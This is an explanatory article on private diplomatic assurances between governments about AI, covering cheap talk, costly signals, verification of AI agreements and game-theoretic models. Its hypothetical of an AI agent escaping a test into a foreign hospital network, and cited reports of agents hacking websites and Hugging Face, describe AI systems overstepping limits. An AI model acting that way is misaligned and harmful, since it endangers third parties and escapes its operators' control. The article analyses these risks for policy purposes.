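# Private assurances between governments about advanced AI: when an unverifiable promise can be believed

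## What a private assurance about AI is

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) also make promises to each other about it, some of them in confidence. In a private assurance about AI, one government tells another that it will not do, or has not done, something with AI that the other fears, and neither announces the statement. The government receiving the assurance usually cannot check it.

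In a hypothetical example of a private assurance, an AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks without step-by-step human direction, gets out of a test at a company in country A and spreads into a hospital network in country B. Appointment systems fail and two hospitals turn ambulances away. Officials in B suspect an attack. That evening, A's foreign minister calls her counterpart and says that the agent came from A, that nobody in her government ordered the intrusion, and that engineers have shut the agent down. She asks him to keep the call secret. B's government has a few hours to decide whether this was an accident or the start of something worse, with little evidence beyond her word.

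Parts of this have already happened. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to press reports collected in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, an OpenAI model also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed it. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said that if the model had been Chinese, "it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". Neither victim was a rival of the US government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either capital "would assure the other a deliberate attack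 was not underway".

In the hospital case, A is the sender, the government that gives the assurance, and B is the recipient, the government that must decide whether to believe it. In *Security Assurances*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2010) distinguishes negative assurances, in which the sender pledges not to threaten or attack the recipient, from positive ones, in which the sender pledges to help if someone else threatens or attacks it. Alliances depend on positive assurances, but governments that fear each other's AI want negative ones. They want these to cover the past as well as the future, because after an accident the recipient most urgently needs to know what the sender has already done.

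Secret reassurance is a private assurance to an adversary that the sender hides from its own public or political opponents. The call between A and B fits this definition if they are rivals and A's minister keeps it quiet because she fears how the opposition in her parliament would use the news. If they were allies keeping the call quiet to protect a police investigation, it would still be a private assurance but not secret reassurance.

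B's difficulty is that the minister would say the same thing if the intrusion had been deliberate. Scholars call such a statement cheap talk because it is no harder to make when the speaker is insincere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them, and describes private diplomatic assurances as "a canonical example" of cheap talk.

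The opposite is a costly signal, an act or statement with a drawback that makes it less attractive to an insincere sender than to a sincere one. Suppose A let B's engineers read the agent's complete logs. A would give away some commercial secrets if it had an accident to explain, but would hand over the proof if it had ordered an attack. B learns from that difference, and would learn much less from a gesture that was equally expensive in both cases. Knopf summarises the political scientist Andrew Kydd's finding that a reassuring signal should be costly enough to deter an expansionist state from sending it, but not so costly that an honest sender is open to attack if the recipient turns out to be expansionist. In models of this kind, the sender's type is its hidden intention, here restrained or aggressive, which the recipient has to infer.

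An audience cost is the political penalty, at home or abroad, for breaking a known promise or threat. An exposure cost is the political penalty a leader faces at home when a private assurance becomes known, whether or not she kept it. A's minister could keep every promise she made to B, and so avoid an audience cost, but still lose her job when the newspapers learn that she secretly apologised to a rival.

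### Pledges, treaties, confidence-building measures and threats

A public pledge can use the same words as a private assurance, but it has a wider audience. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts public policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of "tying hands", which means making it more damaging to go back on one's word. Patell and Guest give the example of a public American vow to use powerful AI only in ways that leave other countries' sovereignty intact. If an American envoy made the same vow to a Chinese official over dinner, the Chinese government would be the only audience.

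A treaty adds a text, a legal obligation and sometimes inspections, and governments bargain over these differences. Knopf recounts that the nuclear-armed states would not write security assurances into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. They gave assurances outside it, often with caveats, and some of the countries without nuclear weapons have periodically asked for legally binding ones. An assurance can therefore be public and still fall well short of a treaty. Treaties are also difficult to reach at present. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that a return to the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work. Kyle Chan of the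 Brookings Institution expressed a similar view to The Straits Times about an arms control treaty for AI. If so, governments that want anything from each other on AI will have to rely on commitments weaker than a treaty.

One weaker form is the confidence-building measure. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, making accidental escalation less likely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports an example, the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. A measure of this sort is a standing arrangement, whereas an assurance is something one government says. In the hospital case, a dedicated telephone line between the two ministries would be the confidence-building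 measure, and what the minister said on it would be the assurance.

Every threat meant to deter includes an assurance. Knopf, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, explains that "One more step and I shoot" deters only a target who believes he will be safe if he stops. A government that warns a rival to keep its agents out of the power grid implicitly promises not to carry out the threat if they stay out. A broken assurance can be harder to detect than an unfulfilled threat. Everyone can see when a state does not carry out a threat, but a state that promised not to build something may build it in a data centre that no foreigner knows about.

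### Five kinds of AI assurance

AI assurances fall into five kinds, which differ in what the sender promises and so in what the recipient would have to know to believe them. The example sentences are invented.

A private assurance can limit what a government will build, as in "We will not develop a missile defence that could stop your nuclear retaliation." *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on mechanisms in computer hardware that could enforce limits on AI, discusses a guarantee of this sort. It would give nuclear-armed states, and states under another's nuclear protection, some confidence that their deterrent still worked. A sincere government might still break such a promise by accident. As Patell and Guest point out, dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product when AI systems become more capable in general, so a government that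 promised to do without them would have to remove or suppress them deliberately.

**Limits on use.** A government might promise, "However strong our systems become, we will not use them to overthrow your government or to disarm your nuclear forces." This leaves the sender free to build. Patell and Guest describe this kind of restraint, in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. They worry that a rival who expects the worst might attack first. Brundage gives a more modest example in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, where a military builds an autonomous weapon and tries to show that it will use it only for defence. In both examples the recipient has to predict a future choice, which a different leader may make.

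**Human control of nuclear decisions.** One government might promise another that a person, and never a machine, will decide whether to launch its missiles. The United States and China agreed on a public version of this promise in 2024. Officials can also widen it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a much looser version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The public therefore has two accounts of one closed conversation, and if either side later accused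 the other of a breach, they might not agree on what had been promised.

An assurance about **safety practice** might be, "We test every advanced model before release, and we run the dangerous tests on machines with no route to the internet." The Straits Times reported that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models. According to Brundage, an outsider would need to believe, among other things, that the developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe or let thieves take its technology and cause one, and that its statements about its precautions are complete and accurate.

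This is a lot for a government to vouch for, since companies do much of the work. Patell and Guest observe that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. They also cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google's DeepMind laboratory as an extension of American state power. A recipient may therefore hold the sender responsible for laboratories that the sender only partly controls.

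**Explanations after an incident.** Government A might tell government B, "The agent in your hospitals came from one of our companies. Nobody in government ordered it, and it is now off." Because this statement is about the past, evidence for it may already exist, for example in logs, and A could choose to share some of it. But B has reason to doubt the statement even if A is honest, because a minister who calls within hours may be repeating what a company told her, and the company may not yet understand what its agent did.

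### Why governments choose a private channel

Domestic opposition is the reason for secrecy that scholars of secret diplomacy have studied most closely. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that leaders resort to secret reassurance when they face significant opposition at home. Her cases are Richard Nixon's assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and the Israeli-Palestinian talks that led to the Oslo accord of 1993. A leader who wanted to reassure a rival about AI could expect similar opposition. Patell and Guest answer the objection that reassuring adversaries is an undue concession by arguing that the United States would be doing it for its own sake, because a preventive war would be so damaging. That may well be right, but a president who doubts that he can win the argument in public has a reason to give the assurance privately.

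A government may also want to keep an assurance secret from its allies. Knopf writes that a nuclear power needs a sizeable arsenal and a visible readiness to use it to protect its allies, but its promises not to use nuclear weapons are more convincing if it cuts the arsenal and gives it fewer roles. AI could produce the same conflict. An American promise to leave China's nuclear forces alone, whatever AI made possible, might reassure Beijing but worry Tokyo.

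A private assurance can also help protect secrets. Brundage notes that the information that would show an AI system to be harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. A private channel reduces that risk by limiting how many people learn the information. If A's minister explained in public which flaw the agent had exploited to enter the hospital network, criminals could immediately try to exploit the same flaw.

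Finally, a government may want room to retreat. Brundage acknowledges that decisively demonstrating good intentions might require a state to give up more flexibility than it can accept. In private, a government can offer a promise, see what it gets in return, and change or drop it without publicly backing down. This should worry the recipient, since a promise that is easy to withdraw is also easy to break. The recipient often cannot tell why a government wants discretion, because a minister who fears her parliament and one who plans to break her word would both ask for it.

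### The puzzle

Yarhi-Milo calls private diplomacy and secret agreements among adversaries major features of international relations, and notes that secret reassurance has sometimes brought cooperation and even peace between old enemies. This seems puzzling if promises become believable because the speaker will suffer for breaking them, since privacy keeps voters, legislators and third countries from punishing a broken promise. By that reasoning, governments should announce any assurance they want a rival to believe, and rivals should disregard private ones.

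The contrast with public promises may be smaller for AI than the theory suggests. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain by it. If they are right, keeping an assurance private removes only a small penalty for breaking it. They also think that a rival who is unsure whether AI will ever give the United States overwhelming power, and unsure what Washington would do with it, needs only enough confidence in the assurance to decide against a preventive war. Regular diplomatic contact provides some noisy evidence to support that confidence.

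Yarhi-Milo's explanation of why secrecy itself can reassure a recipient starts from the risk of exposure. A leader who makes a promise in secret gives her adversary something to publish.

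## What outsiders can and cannot check about a state's AI

A government that can check an assurance itself does not have to rely on the sender's fear of exposure. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could photograph each other's missile silos from space. A government that receives an assurance about AI can observe less, and how much less depends on what the sender has promised.

### Two claims to confirm

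Suppose government A privately assures government B that it has no AI system able to find and track B's nuclear submarines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that to check such a promise, B has to confirm both that the AI work A declares complies with it and that A does no large-scale AI work beyond what it declares. Patell and Guest adapt this to promises of restraint, where B must believe that the AI systems it knows about lack the ability or the tendency to threaten it, and that A has no other highly capable systems.

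B needs both claims to be true. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating government will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so a set of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. If B had a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 10% chance of spotting a secret data centre, A would build the secret data centre.

Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only large-scale work, which they define as using thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Companies need at least roughly that much computing power to develop the most capable models. But a government might need far less to run a finished model against a few targets or to train a narrow military system, so a submarine-tracking program could well fall below the threshold. Baker and colleagues concede that a leading model may be dangerous even in small-scale use.

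### Testing a model that the recipient knows about

B could ask to test A's best-known model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so B's experts might ask this one for help locating submarines and see whether it refuses. The result would hold only for the version they tested. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Patell and Guest note that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. Because A always has the weights, its engineers could remove the refusals in April even if the model had refused every request in March. B would therefore also need evidence that nobody had altered the model since the test.

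B would also have to know what to test for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the computing power used in training as a stand-in for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to check for danger directly. B might confirm that a model was trained with less computing power than an agreed limit and still not know whether the model could find B's submarines.

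### Ruling out systems that nobody has declared

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explains why negative claims are much harder to prove than positive ones. A state can show that it has an ability by using it, but to show that it lacks one, it must produce a lot of varied evidence, and a suspicious rival can always suppose that it left something out. For example, a government might give a convincing account of one research team's work, but it would struggle to prove that no other team is doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

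One proposed method is to count the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, since their number is finite. The more of state A's chips state B can match to permitted work, the fewer A has left for anything else. This reduces B's doubt but does not remove it. If A owned a million advanced chips and B could account for 95 per cent of them, the other 50,000 would still be many times the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale. A might also have secretly made chips that B never included in the million. The method gets weaker over time as well, because better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

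Secret data centres are hard to find. Satellites can spot a large one above ground, but Baker and colleagues point out that a state could build underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. However, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and their employees might reveal the project.

### Civilian and military work on the same machines

Even if B finds a data centre, it may not learn what the site is for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that one cluster of chips can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government could truthfully say that a site trains commercial chatbots and also use it for weapons research.

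*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the overlap between military and civilian uses affected attempts to control 24 weapons technologies. It compares them on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The recipient of an assurance has to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more about other things when the technology is highly integrated.

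Long-range ballistic missiles were among the easier cases for arms control, because they are recognisable and have few uses. Peaceful nuclear activity is hard to tell from military activity, but nuclear technology has so few uses that states could admit inspectors without exposing much else. Ships are widely used, so shipyard inspections would reveal a lot, but observers can tell a battleship from a cargo vessel without going aboard. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons.

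AI may fall in the dead zone because businesses and armies both use it, and an operator can switch a cluster from civilian to military work by loading different software. Daley is somewhat more hopeful because large clusters are industrial installations that need a great deal of power and equipment from a concentrated supply chain. The two views are compatible if one separates the machines from their use. A recipient has a fair chance of estimating how much computing power a rival has, but is much less likely to learn what the rival does with it.

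### When inspection helps the inspector attack

If B cannot see enough from outside, A could let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments usually refuse because inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting state how to win a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher offers the first state a reward for not arming. Without inspectors, such a deal is possible only if

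δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what a cheater expects to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, which is therefore the most the watcher can offer as a reward. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, at which point everybody learns of it, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects a round that has not succeeded. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. W is the value of its position once it has armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ, a little below 1, makes future gains and losses count slightly less.

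Suppose δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the deal is worth 10, an attempt costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, and success would improve the cheater's position by 40. The cheater's expected gain is 3, and the deal works if the watcher detects at least 22 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If success were worth 110, the watcher would have to detect every attempt, and if it were worth more, even perfect detection would not be enough. AI might offer a gain that large, which is one form of the power-shift problem.

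Inspectors raise τ, but they may also find weak points in a base's defences or recruit informants, which would leave the inspected state worse off in a later conflict. A deal must allow enough access to satisfy the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. Sometimes no level of access does both, and the two states go on arming although both would be better off if they stopped.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three very different periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the doubts that remained contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period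 covered only the largest warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Iraq was hiding its security arrangements from an enemy, but to outsiders this looked the same as hiding weapons. Any government that receives an AI assurance could face the same problem. If A refused to let B's engineers into a data centre, B could not tell whether A was protecting a secret weapons programme or its companies' trade secrets. Daley lists what inspectors might learn while checking a single training run, including how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

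Daley also thinks that better monitoring could make agreement harder. AI can help an inspector draw conclusions from scraps of data, so a state that fears this hands over less. The inspector is then less certain and asks for more access. Politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable, and opponents of a deal can always demand more proof. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

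### How soon better tools could be ready

Researchers are trying to avoid this trade-off with tools that would let a recipient check one fact about an AI system and learn nothing else. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which A's machines would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that commit A to a file's contents without revealing them. A would later send the file to a data centre built and guarded jointly by A and B. Computers there would check that the file matched the commitment and run B's tests on it, and only the results would leave the building.

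The commitments could come from chips or from separate devices. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without seeing each other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used these tools to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Engineers could instead attach new hardware to the networks that connect the chips to record what passes between them.

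Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate a joint system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as unverifiable now and "maybe" verifiable after the same effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". These forecasts are fairly optimistic given that the team's assumptions included rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small data centres.

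Baker and colleagues put more weight on the obstacles, and expect that states could get around both chip-based checks and separate monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. The record of existing security features supports this view. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in this type of technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and the team estimates that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

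Separate devices avoid the need to replace chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months, but covering a whole country seems likely to take longer. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might need a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions, though a state that accepted larger errors could put one on each rack of servers. Harack and colleagues themselves allow at least a year, and perhaps a few, to prepare before full-scale checks could begin.

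Publications from 2026 do not settle the disagreement. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a type of hardware that enforces limits, would take "several years" to develop. In April, Harack (2026) argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In August, Daley called it conjecture whether monitoring could keep secrets separate from evidence when the opponent is a hostile state. Researchers had by then measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he did not think this showed that a whole system would withstand such an opponent.

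All these forecasts depend on political will, and most of the tools also need many people to cooperate, which is a particular problem for private assurances. A leader who is hiding a promise from her own parliament can hardly ask every large data centre in the country to install monitoring equipment for a rival. She might arrange a test of one model, or let a few foreign engineers read a set of logs. A better technical check would probably make the assurance harder to keep secret.

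### Intelligence as an unofficial check

A state can spy on the sender without its permission. The 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* classes checks that need little or no access as "national technical means", and separates them from checks that depend on the other state's consent or on rules about hardware. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification include national intelligence, as well as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which the sender would have to allow. All three rely mainly on people, and states could use them sooner than new hardware.

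Human sources are useful mainly because large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. A state that wanted to break a promise could use a small, closely watched team instead. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

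Intelligence gathering is better at detecting large AI projects than at showing what they are doing. Harack and colleagues expect it to reveal the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its spending on chips and power, and to make false declarations riskier. But they do not expect spies or hackers to provide reliable, continuous knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centres. If B's agents found an undeclared site, B would know that A had misled it. Finding none would give B only a weak reason to believe A, because A might have hidden a site well.

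B may also be unable to use what it learns. If it confronted A with a stolen document, A could work out who had leaked it. If it showed the document to a third government, that government might suspect a forgery. A private assurance could still help B's intelligence service by giving analysts something specific to test. For example, "We have closed the research programme at this site" is easier to investigate than "We mean you no harm."

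Governments sometimes accept promises they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. According to Harack and colleagues, this is partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. The Soviet Union then violated the convention on a large scale. A government receiving such a promise therefore has to consider how much damage a lie would do, as well as how likely it is to catch one.

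### The five kinds of assurance compared

Some of the five kinds of AI assurance are easier to check than others. Promises about safety practice are probably the easiest, because they concern what many employees see every day. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers could reveal whether a company's staff follow security rules that affect their daily work. Promises about nuclear decisions are probably the hardest, because the software may need little computing power and is part of one of the most secret systems a state has.

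The victim of an incident has an unusual advantage in checking the explanation, because some of the evidence is on its own machines. The commitments that Harack and colleagues describe could also help. If A's companies had routinely made such commitments to their logs before the accident, B could confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs afterwards. The logs might show that an agent escaped from a test, but they could not prove that no official had wanted it to escape.

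The ratings in the table are inferences from these studies, none of which graded private assurances in this way.

| Assurance | How far a recipient could check it | What it could observe | How soon | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a government builds | Partly | Chip purchases, power use and large construction sites; later, declared training runs | Broad outline now; declared runs after a few years of serious joint effort | Secret or scattered clusters, small specialised systems, later changes to a tested model |
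| Limits on use | Very little | Past behaviour; later, whether declared data centres ran large forbidden jobs | Past behaviour now; large jobs in a few years | Small-scale use, and what a future leader will decide |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Least of the five | Published doctrine, and whatever spies learn about procedures | Now, but with little improvement in sight | The software in the command system, and how officers would use it in a crisis |
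| Safety practice | Most of the five, if the sender cooperates | Staff accounts, security routines, test results for declared models | Interviews and small trials soon; secure testing on a large scale in a few years | Undeclared models, and dangers that the tests do not measure |
| Explanation after an incident | Partly | Traces on the recipient's own machines, logs that the sender shares, whether the intrusion stops | Possibly within days if the sender opens its records | Spoken orders, missing records, and the intentions of officials |

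## Signalling models: why a private promise is usually discounted

A recipient that cannot check an assurance still knows that the sender chose to give it. In signalling models, how much the recipient should learn from that choice depends on how often an insincere sender would have given the same assurance.

### How a message changes a belief

In the standard model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. State B starts with a prior belief, the probability it puts on A being aggressive before it hears anything. A then sends a message or stays silent. B considers how likely each type of government was to do that, adjusts its belief and decides how to act.

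In an illustrative case, B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A is aggressive. B would act preventively at anything above 30 per cent, for example by sabotaging A's data centres before AI made A too strong to resist, so it is about to act. Then A offers to let B's engineers into several of its military AI laboratories. A restrained government would make this offer 90 per cent of the time, and an aggressive one, which has more to hide, 45 per cent.

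If 1,000 governments were in A's position, 600 would be restrained and 400 aggressive. Of these, 540 restrained governments and 180 aggressive ones would make the offer, so 25 per cent of the 720 governments making it would be aggressive. The offer therefore lowers B's estimate of the chance that A is aggressive from 40 to 25 per cent, and B holds back.

One in four governments making this offer would be aggressive, so the offer does not prove that A is restrained. It was still enough, because B only needed to put the chance that A is aggressive below 30 per cent. The offer would have worked even if aggressive governments made it 57 per cent of the time. If A had made no offer, B would have raised its estimate of that chance to 79 per cent, because 220 of the 280 governments that make no offer are aggressive.

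Now suppose that A makes no offer, and its envoy says in private, "We will never use AI against you." All 600 restrained governments and all 400 aggressive ones would say this, so B's belief that A is aggressive stays at 40 per cent, and B acts. The promise would be just as useless if only half of each group made it, because B can learn from it only if one group is more likely to make it than the other.

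### Why both types say the same thing

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why a statement tends to be discounted when making it does not change what either side stands to gain or lose. In his model, one state is deciding how much to seize from another and does not know how hard the other would fight. The threatened state can first make any such statement it likes, but the first state seizes the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. If one statement led to a smaller seizure, every threatened state would make it, whether or not it was true. A government giving an assurance wants to look harmless rather than tough, but the recipient has the same reason to ignore it.

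Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister privately told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The threat was true, but German leaders gave it little weight because they expected Russia to exaggerate. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. London gave this private show of restraint some credit, which may be partly why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July. A real recipient can therefore make a mistake that the perfectly rational recipient in Fearon's model would avoid.

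*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make their statements informative. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, or sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops.

However, an expensive act is not always good evidence. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that mobilisation costs money but also raises a state's chance of winning a war, so a state can bluff by mobilising. A government that built costly AI defences to prove its peaceful aims would raise a similar doubt, because the defences would also make it stronger.

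Fearon was mainly concerned with threats. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied costly signals to reassurance, using the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's approach to the West at the end of the Cold War as his case. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the laboratory example, a restrained A might accept the risk that B's engineers learn something useful for an attack, because it badly wants the two states to stop preparing for war. An aggressive A would be less willing to take that risk because it values that outcome less. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects.

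### Four kinds of cost

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) expands Fearon's two costs to four, distinguished by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. A sunk cost is one the sender incurs now and never recovers. An installment cost falls due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. With tied hands, the sender incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. A reducible cost is one the sender incurs now but can recover by doing what it said. Quek's example is a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters, which are worth most to it if the war comes.

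Quek tested these costs on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. They learned which kind of cost X faced and whether it was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The table lists his results beside examples from CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), in which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the same four costs to AI.

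| Cost | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | Average rating in Quek's experiments at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
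| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investments in AI models that people can interpret more easily | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Threats that carried a low cost were no more credible than costless ones, except when the cost was reducible. A high cost clearly made threats more credible in every case except installments, where the difference from a costless threat was small enough to be due to chance. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of those who read about a costless threat still found it credible, although a strict reading of the theory implies they should have ignored it. The participants were members of the public judging threats between imaginary countries, and intelligence analysts judging a rival's promise may be harder to convince.

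The experiments stated the costs outright, but the cost is harder to judge in the AI examples because a government may want testing facilities and interpretable models for its own reasons. Patell and Guest argue that developers and governments already have an interest in research into getting AI models to follow their developers' rules, so spending on it reveals little unless the government spends more than it otherwise would. An aggressive government also has a reason to fund this research, since it wants weapons that obey it.

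A private promise has none of the four costs unless the sender adds one. A government cannot tie its hands by public commitment without an audience, so theories of secret reassurance rely on the risk of exposure instead. The sender could still add one of the other costs in private, for instance by giving the recipient something valuable. CSET warns that a government and its companies can send contradictory messages, and a minister can hardly ask a company to support a promise it does not know about.

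### When the sender expects overwhelming power

Patell and Guest ask whether any of these costs would work if the sender were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for it to impose its preferred outcomes on every other state and keep doing so. They start with the hardest case, in which everyone knows that the United States will gain one. They acknowledge that it is far from clear whether AI could provide such an advantage.

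In their model, A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses how costly a signal to send. B sees the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it to subjugate B. Lasting peace has a payoff of zero for both sides, and war has a payoff of −*c* for each. Subjugation gives B a payoff of −*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is worse than war. It gives A a payoff of *V*<sub>D</sub> if A is aggressive and zero if A is restrained.

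Suppose, again for illustration, that war would cost A 10 and that an aggressive A values domination at 50. A restrained A would pay a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then dominate B. An aggressive government would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail in the same way, since A owes them whether or not it attacks.

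In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can distinguish themselves because they will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Patell and Guest's model reverses this condition. B's patience is worth more to an aggressive A than to a restrained one, so the aggressive government has more to gain from looking trustworthy.

Tied hands can work, because A incurs the penalty only if it attacks. If the penalty were at least 50, even an aggressive A would keep the peace. It would still promise restraint, so B would not find out which type it was facing, but B would no longer need to know. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between a signal, which reveals what a government wants, and a commitment, which changes what it has an incentive to do.

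Patell and Guest find one situation in which tied hands would also reveal A's type. An aggressive A might fear war less than it fears B catching up while A leaves its advantage unused. If the penalty for breaking the promise were heavy enough, this A would refuse to make it. B would then recognise A as aggressive and start the preventive war that the promise was meant to avoid.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that voters at home would impose it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the United States would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered by out-innovating its rivals, but they think it is probably too small to make a promise credible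 by itself.

The general difficulty has been called the **power-shift problem**. A fine that would hurt a government today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer. Its behaviour today is also weak evidence of how it will behave later, since other states can still constrain it now. Fearon's article contains an older version, in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Each knows exactly what the other wants, and neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated meetings do not help, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to the next.

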